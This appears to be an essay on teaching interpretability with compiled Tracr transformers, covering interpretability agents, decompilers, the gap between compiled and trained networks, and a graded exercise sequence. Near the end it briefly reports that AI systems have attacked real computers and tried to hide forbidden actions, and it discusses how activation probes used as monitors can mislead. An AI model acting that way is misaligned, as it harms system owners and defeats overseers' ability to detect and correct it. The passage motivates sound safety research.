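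Agents can also find components themselves. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes a system built on Claude Opus 4.7 that proposes hypotheses about trained networks, runs the interventions and checks the results. In the language model Pythia-1B, the system found a head that helps answer questions about what another person believes. Without that head, the model's accuracy on those questions fell from 86 to 34 per cent, but it still predicted ordinary text almost as well.

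Agents are still weak at interpreting results. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, including ones running Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had to search the 131,072 features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from a language model and choose the one that best represented a given concept. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for finding features that respond to the concept and not to similar text, close to the 98.9 for features chosen by experts. When the chosen features were amplified to push the model's writing towards the concept, the best agent's choices scored only 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts'.

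Claude Opus 5 showed both good and bad practice. When looking for a feature for cats, it tested a promising candidate on the phrase "Copycat killer" and rightly rejected it because the response was even stronger than for real cats. When looking for a feature for Portuguese, it ran a sound test with matching sentences in three languages but drew the wrong conclusion, submitting a feature that had responded more strongly to the English sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81).

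Barez and colleagues add that current tools for reading a model's internals have not given such agents a clear advantage, and that agents can also work from behaviour alone.

### Translating weights back into programs

Another approach is to train a network to predict a compiled transformer's RASP program from its weights. Tracr makes this possible because it can generate as many pairs of programs and weights as the training requires.

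In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Hannes Thurnherr and Kaspar Riesen trained a decompiler on transformers compiled from about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines. On 1,000 new programs, it reproduced the original exactly 26 per cent of the time, and 91 per cent of its outputs compiled. In 73 per cent of cases the output behaved like the original, though the code sometimes differed. For example, the decompiler might write "the absolute value of x" where the original had "x if x is positive, otherwise 0", which makes no difference when x is a count.

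A decompiler could match a program's behaviour and still get its algorithm wrong. In a sample of 10,000 of the random programs, about 60 per cent gave the same outputs as at least one other program.

*Inverse Tracr* (Baker, 2023), a Cambridge master's thesis, had already tried this on less tidy networks. Some were Tracr networks with the residual stream compressed to half its size. Others started from random weights and learned to match the output of every layer of a Tracr network. The table shows the results for each type. A token here is one item in a line of the program, such as an operation or a variable.

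| Networks | Examples for training | Tokens right | Programs at least 90% right | Programs entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | about 900,000 | 73.0% | 13.3% | 0.4% |
| Compressed | 150,000 | 66.4% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| Trained | 71,000 | 60.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The results get worse as the networks become more realistic, but the training data also shrinks, so we can't tell from the table how much each contributes to the decline. Baker also saw the decompilers for compressed and trained networks memorise their examples instead of learning a general method. The 60 per cent for trained networks may partly reflect which operations are common in the random programs, since almost none of the outputs came close to a complete program.

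Even on plain compiled networks, elementwise operations were the hardest to recover, because Tracr can merge several of them into one MLP layer. Thurnherr and Riesen may have done better than Baker on whole programs partly because their decompiler generated one token at a time and could condition each token on the earlier ones, while Baker's predicted the whole program at once.

Neither decompiler is ready for large networks. Thurnherr and Riesen's is about a thousand times larger than the networks it decompiles, and they say a person may need several minutes to understand even the short programs it produces.

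Huang and colleagues need no training pairs. They rewrite an ordinary trained network as an enormous program, then delete whatever doesn't affect the answers. For one network that finds the most frequent letter, this cut the program from more than 16 million lines to three.

For a plain Tracr network, a student may not need a neural decompiler because, as Baker points out, an ordinary program could reverse the compiler. Rotating the residual stream, as described earlier, would probably defeat both methods, but not an agent that runs interventions, because a rotation doesn't change the result of any replacement.

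### What to set as homework

None of these studies tested students, so the advice here is inferred from the agents' results. A teacher should assume that an agent can produce a complete take-home report on a small compiled network, with a circuit, tags, descriptions, working code and plots. Models from early 2026 already did much of this for less than two dollars a circuit. Writing a new program for every class keeps students from looking up the answer, but an agent can still work it out.

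Predictions are better evidence of understanding if students write them in class, without a computer. For example, the teacher could give them `frac_prevs` and the input "cxxa", for which the output is 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, and ask how the output would change if the indicator for the second letter were 0 instead of 1 and everything else stayed the same. The right prediction is 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4. A student who writes 0, 0, 2/3, 1/2 has changed only the second answer, so the teacher can explain that later positions read from that letter too.

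An oral defence can begin with the student's report. The teacher might pick one experiment and ask what result would have changed the student's mind, or add a decoy head to the network and ask which plots would look different. Five minutes is probably enough to find out whether the student understands the experiments, even if an agent wrote the code.

Asking students to design a decisive test works best under the same conditions. As homework, it offers little protection against students using AI, since GPT-5.4 already scored 1.71 out of 2 for its designs. In class, the teacher can present two explanations of the same head, such as "attends equally to all letters so far" and "favours x's", and ask for one experiment that would give different numbers depending on which is correct. This also avoids most of the disagreement between markers, because they only have to check whether the numbers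 would differ.

Students can also use agents openly and get marks for checking the agents' work. The teacher hands out an agent's report and its raw measurements, and students score each description from 0 to 2 and justify every point they deduct. The report on the Portuguese feature would suit this well, because the agent's own measurements refute its conclusion.

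## What the exercises show about trained networks and where they mislead

A student who has explained every component of a rotated Tracr network knows how to form a hypothesis and test it by replacing activations, a skill that is useful on any transformer. But these networks are unusually easy to analyze, and some habits that work on them fail on other networks.

| In a compiled network | Habit this rewards | In a trained network |
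|---|---|---|
| Each variable has its own dimensions | Looking for one place where a variable is stored | Variables may share dimensions |
| Variables lie along the axes | Printing the stream and reading off the values | Single dimensions rarely mean anything |
| Most weights are zero | Assuming that active components matter to the task | Nearly everything is active |
| Heads select a position or ignore it | Describing attention as a yes/no rule | Heads give positions graded weights |
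| There is no layer normalisation | Treating contributions as independent | Each contribution affects the scale of the others |
| Each variable has one route | Ruling out a component after one replacement | Another component may take over |
| The output is one definite value | Checking only whether the answer changed | Components raise and lower many probabilities |

### Where the habits fail

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched five language models for the neurons behind six tasks, including addition and science questions. They searched separately for each example. In the median case, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4 per cent of one example's circuit. A student who found "the addition neurons" from one sum would mostly find different ones in the next. Li and Subramani mention superposition as one possible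 reason.

Researchers disagree about how much overlap there is. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its best-known evidence for superposition, which came from an early image-recognition network called InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret, but Cammarata reports that 99 to 100 per cent were with later improvements to the architecture and the same model size and training data. The essay is informal and presents a working hypothesis. It also concerns neurons, whereas Tracr's private dimensions are in the residual stream. Students should check each network for overlap.

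Reading the axes fails even on simple tasks. Huang and colleagues trained a network with a 256-dimensional stream to find the most frequent letter in a string. Its individual dimensions have no obvious meaning, but the weights become readable when multiplied together. If E turns tokens into vectors, and Q and K are a head's query and key matrices, the product

EᵀQᵀKE

has one row for each token that could be reading and one column for each token it could read from. The 256 dimensions cancel out, leaving a table much like a RASP selector. A student who only prints the stream would never see it.

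In an unmodified Tracr network, an active component almost certainly belongs to the circuit. Li and Subramani used the search method EAP-IG to look for circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a second search method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP layers, which the model seems to need for everything. A student who removes a circuit and sees the model fail should therefore also remove the circuit of an unrelated task.

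Attention works differently in compiled and trained sorting networks. The compiled `sort_unique` moves each number to a target position. Huang and colleagues found a different algorithm in a trained network that writes the sorted list one number at a time. Given 10, 15, 4, 9, it first writes 4. One head then attends to the numbers larger than 4, giving the most weight to 9, less to 10 and less still to 15. The MLP layer selects the number with the most weight. After 15, no larger number remains, so the attention spreads out and the MLP layer ends the list. A student who expects a yes/no selector would mistake the attention to 10 for an error, and one who looks for target positions would not find any.

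Layer normalisation makes components affect each other even when they write to different dimensions. Suppose the residual stream at one position is (3, −3, 1, −1), where one component wrote the first two numbers and another wrote the last two. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is √5, so the next layer receives the third number as 1/√5, or about 0.45. If a student sets the first component's output to zero, the standard deviation falls to √½ and the next layer receives the third number as 1.41, about three times its earlier value, although the student meant to change only the first two numbers.

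Replacing one component at a time can also miss one that has a backup. In the Llama-3-8B addition circuit that Khan and colleagues studied, most of the damage from removing the main head for the third number appeared only when they removed its backups too.

RASP programs return definite values, but Lindner and colleagues note that components in real models often make some tokens more likely and others less likely. Suppose three components add 2, 1.5 and −1 to the score of the right answer, and the only alternative has a score of 0. The right answer then has a probability of 92 per cent. Removing the third component raises this to 97 per cent, so the component matters even though the answer stays the same and the model does better without it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* contains a real example of such a component. GPT-2 Small had to continue "The war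 lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. The feature ranked 14th of 137 by influence favoured small numbers over large ones.

### Whether this matters for teaching

Gupta and colleagues say the artificiality of Tracr's networks threatens the validity of any evaluation that uses them. If researchers adjust a search method until it works on networks full of zeros, the method may end up relying on those zeros. Lindner and colleagues largely agree. They advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum bar and warn that tools might exploit the neat alignment of variables with axes.

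The two groups disagree more about what it means when a method fails. Gupta and colleagues write that a method that can't find accurate circuits in InterpBench won't give faithful results in state-of-the-art language models. Lindner and colleagues allow that a method might depend on something that real models have and compiled ones lack. Edge attribution patching did badly on InterpBench but well on published language-model circuits, which supports Lindner and colleagues' view. This comparison isn't conclusive because the published circuits may be incomplete, but a failure on a network with a known circuit still needs an explanation before anyone discards the method.

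The objection is weaker for teaching than for benchmarking in one way. A benchmark score is useful only if it predicts how a method will do elsewhere. An instructor can tell students which properties are artificial, and unlike a search algorithm, students can take this into account.

The objection still applies to grading, because a good mark on an exercise doesn't show that students can design an intervention if they can solve it by listing whatever isn't zero. Decoys and rotation solve that problem, but they don't give students practice with normalisation, backups or probabilities. Finding the circuit in `frac_prevs` works well as a minimum requirement for moving on to GPT-2, but it doesn't prove that a student is ready.

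Compiled networks also help build intuition, within limits. Lindner and colleagues note that Tracr makes the relationship between a program and a transformer fully explicit, which no trained network does. They also caution that learned models may use a wider variety of algorithms, and the sorting example supports this. An instructor should present a compiled network as one way to do a task, and ask students to think of another way before they examine a trained network.

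### Whether training produces programs

Compiled models would be a poor introduction to trained ones if ordinary training never produced anything like a RASP program. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen addressed this by restricting what training could produce. According to Kwon and Rager, each attention head must follow a yes/no rule for every combination of key and query, and the variables stay separate in the residual stream. The trained network then translates directly into Python, which people can inspect with ordinary debugging tools.

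Yes/no choices are hard to train because they don't change gradually. The method therefore starts with soft choices and hardens them by lowering a temperature, T. Apart from random noise that the method also adds, each option's weight is proportional to exp(s/T), where s is its score. For scores of 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 1. At T = 0.1, the first option's weight is above 0.9999.

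The resulting programs did well on short algorithmic tasks such as reversal and sorting. They were only moderately good at classifying text and finding names in it, and performance declined on longer sequences. These results show that training can find a program when it is restricted to programs, but they don't show what unrestricted training does.

Huang and colleagues addressed that question in 2026 by decompiling small GPT-2-style networks trained in the ordinary way. They first rewrite the whole network in D-RASP, a version of RASP with graded attention, so that every path through the network becomes a separate variable. Even a one-layer, one-head network needs 13 lines: four selectors that compare tokens or positions with tokens or positions, two averages, one MLP operation, five contributions to the output and the final prediction.

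This translation is exact only if the network would behave the same with a simpler form of layer normalisation:

(x − x̄)/σ(x) · γ + β → (x − x̄) · γ′ + β

Here x̄ is the average of the vector x, σ(x) is its standard deviation, and γ and β are learned. The replacement uses a fixed scale γ′ instead of dividing by σ(x), which varies with the input.

The second stage shortens the program. An automated search removes every line that isn't needed to produce the answers, then tries to replace the remaining weight tables with simple rules such as "key equals query". Decompilation succeeds if the program gives the same answers as the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs. For the task of finding the most frequent letter, the final program averages the tokens over the whole string and outputs the letter with the largest average. For "abac", the averages are 1/2 for a and 1/4 each for b and c,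 so the answer is a.

The networks were trained on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150. For each task, the table shows results for the network that performed best on longer inputs. In the formal-language tasks, the network must list which symbols could come next in a string that follows a given rule.

| Tasks | Worked on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Failed on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
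|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. The networks for the five formal languages that worked on longer inputs but could not be decompiled all needed real layer normalisation. One of these languages was brackets nested at most three deep. Networks for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 could be decompiled, so the obstacle at depth 3 may be the particular network rather than the task.

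Some recovered programs would look familiar to a student of RASP. To copy a list such as 14, 23, 6, 9, one head first marks each number with the one before it. When the network has just written 23, a second head finds the position marked "23" and copies the number there, which is 6. Researchers call this second head an induction head, and they have found such heads in language models too. The program for brackets nested at most four deep uses the beginning-of-sequence token much as Tracr does. One head averages over the string so far, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and that token. Another opening bracket is allowed if

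share of opening − share of closing < 4 × share of beginning tokens

Since there is exactly one beginning token, its share converts the others back into counts.

These results are good evidence that ordinary training can produce short, RASP-like programs, but they don't show how often it does. Huang and colleagues tried many settings and chose the network that generalised best, and a 90 per cent match allows one answer in ten to differ. D-RASP also permits arbitrary tables of attention scores, so Tracr couldn't compile all of these programs.

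The link between generalising and being decompilable is strong but imperfect. On one copying task, all ten networks trained from different random starts handled longer inputs, but only seven could be decompiled. A network that fails on longer inputs may not have a neat program even for the training lengths. Of six networks that were nearly perfect at the training lengths and poor beyond them, three could be decompiled when the program had to match the network only at the training lengths.

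Because of the random starts, it is also fairer to mark the algorithm than the edges when students work on trained networks. Ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter gave seven different pruned graphs but only one program. An instructor who graded a student's edges against another student's network would mark correct edges as wrong.

Huang and colleagues did not test language models. They doubt that a whole language model could be a short program, because its training data is so varied. But they think, mainly because of induction heads, that it might contain small programs for particular tasks.

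### A trained model with a published answer

The completion about the war is useful for teaching because its mechanism is partly known. In a 2023 analysis, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons in GPT-2 Small that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire, an interpretability company, used the same task to check a newer method, circuit tracing.

Circuit tracing starts by training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers. This one had 589,824 features, each meant to respond to something recognisable. The researchers traced which features influenced the prediction for one sentence, the one with 1711. They then varied the starting year over about 100 sentences and calculated how much each chosen feature favoured each possible ending.

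The method found features that favour larger numbers, without the laborious interventions of the original study, but many behaved differently from the published neurons. One of the most influential favoured endings above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would support 62 even after 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was 1711, which looks more like a memorised case than a comparison. A third favoured even numbers after odd ones and, in ordinary text, responded just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

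With a compiled network, we could check the program to see which account is right. Here the disagreement has several possible explanations. The transcoder may divide the computation differently from the neurons, and its reconstruction is imperfect. Choosing features from one sentence may have included irrelevant ones, and scoring each feature alone ignores how they work together. Goodfire could not determine why some features responded to one thing in ordinary text and appeared to do another in this task.

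That makes the disagreement a good assignment. Students could choose features using many starting years instead of one and see whether the odd features drop out. They could then replace the activations of the remaining features, since the published comparison relies on calculated contributions.

### An order of exercises

Neither Lindner and colleagues nor the courses described earlier measured what students learned, so the case for teaching with compiled models rests on argument. In a simple trial, half a class would study compiled models and the other half would study small trained ones for the same number of hours. Both groups would then predict the results of interventions on a trained network that neither had seen.

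Without such evidence, a sensible order is to remove the artificial properties a few at a time:

| Step | Network | What is new | What to mark against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain `frac_prevs` | Replacing activations | The program |
| 2 | The same, with a decoy and rotation | Active parts that don't matter, unreadable axes | The program |
| 3 | InterpBench network that labels tokens by frequency | Trained weights, unknown encodings | The planted heads and MLP layers |
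| 4 | Small transformer trained to sort | Graded attention, layer normalisation, an algorithm nobody chose | A decompiled program and the student's predictions |
| 5 | GPT-2 Small completing the year | Probabilities, many tasks in one model | Published analyses that partly disagree |
| 6 | A larger open model | No published answer | Predictions and control experiments |

Step 4 is the most important change, because the instructor no longer decides what the algorithm is. Sorting is a safe choice because Huang and colleagues trained ten sorting networks with one layer and one head, and all ten handled longer inputs and could be decompiled. They found two different programs among the ten, so a class that trains its own networks may have something to compare. Students who have already solved `sort_unique` will also have a wrong hypothesis to test.

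For step 5, Barez and colleagues provide notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods in their survey. In step 6, students have no answer key, so they need controls. Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set containing the same numbers of heads and MLP layers, and with other tasks' circuits. Students should also use two search methods, because the circuit found can depend on the method. In Li and Subramani's study, two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23 per cent of the components found by either, less than the 56 per cent shared by one method's circuits for two different tasks.

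If a tool gives a puzzling result on GPT-2, students can also run it on the network from step 2 to check whether they are using it correctly.

### Explaining less than the whole network

Full explanations are also becoming less central to the research that students may go on to do. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., December 2025) described how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

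One reason is that models' written reasoning may reveal less about what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so Anthropic wants monitors that inspect activations directly. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computers or tried to hide forbidden actions in a series of incidents. Investigators need to know what led a model to act, which is a narrower question than how the whole network works.

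Naming every component of `frac_prevs` prepares students poorly for work on trained networks if it teaches them that the goal is a complete diagram. Testing a specific claim about a network is still useful, and instructors can focus the exercises on this skill by asking a narrow question and limiting the number of interventions.

Compiled models can also teach students how monitors mislead. One common monitor is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some fact from a model's activations. Lindner and colleagues suggest trying probes on compiled models, where the right interpretation is known. In `frac_prevs`, a probe for "this letter is an x" is perfect before the first MLP layer runs, because the input already identifies the letter. In the version with a decoy head, another probe can read the running fraction of c's just as well, even though the network multiplies that number by zero.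 Students who train both probes and then replace the values the probes read will find that a perfect score doesn't mean the network uses the information.
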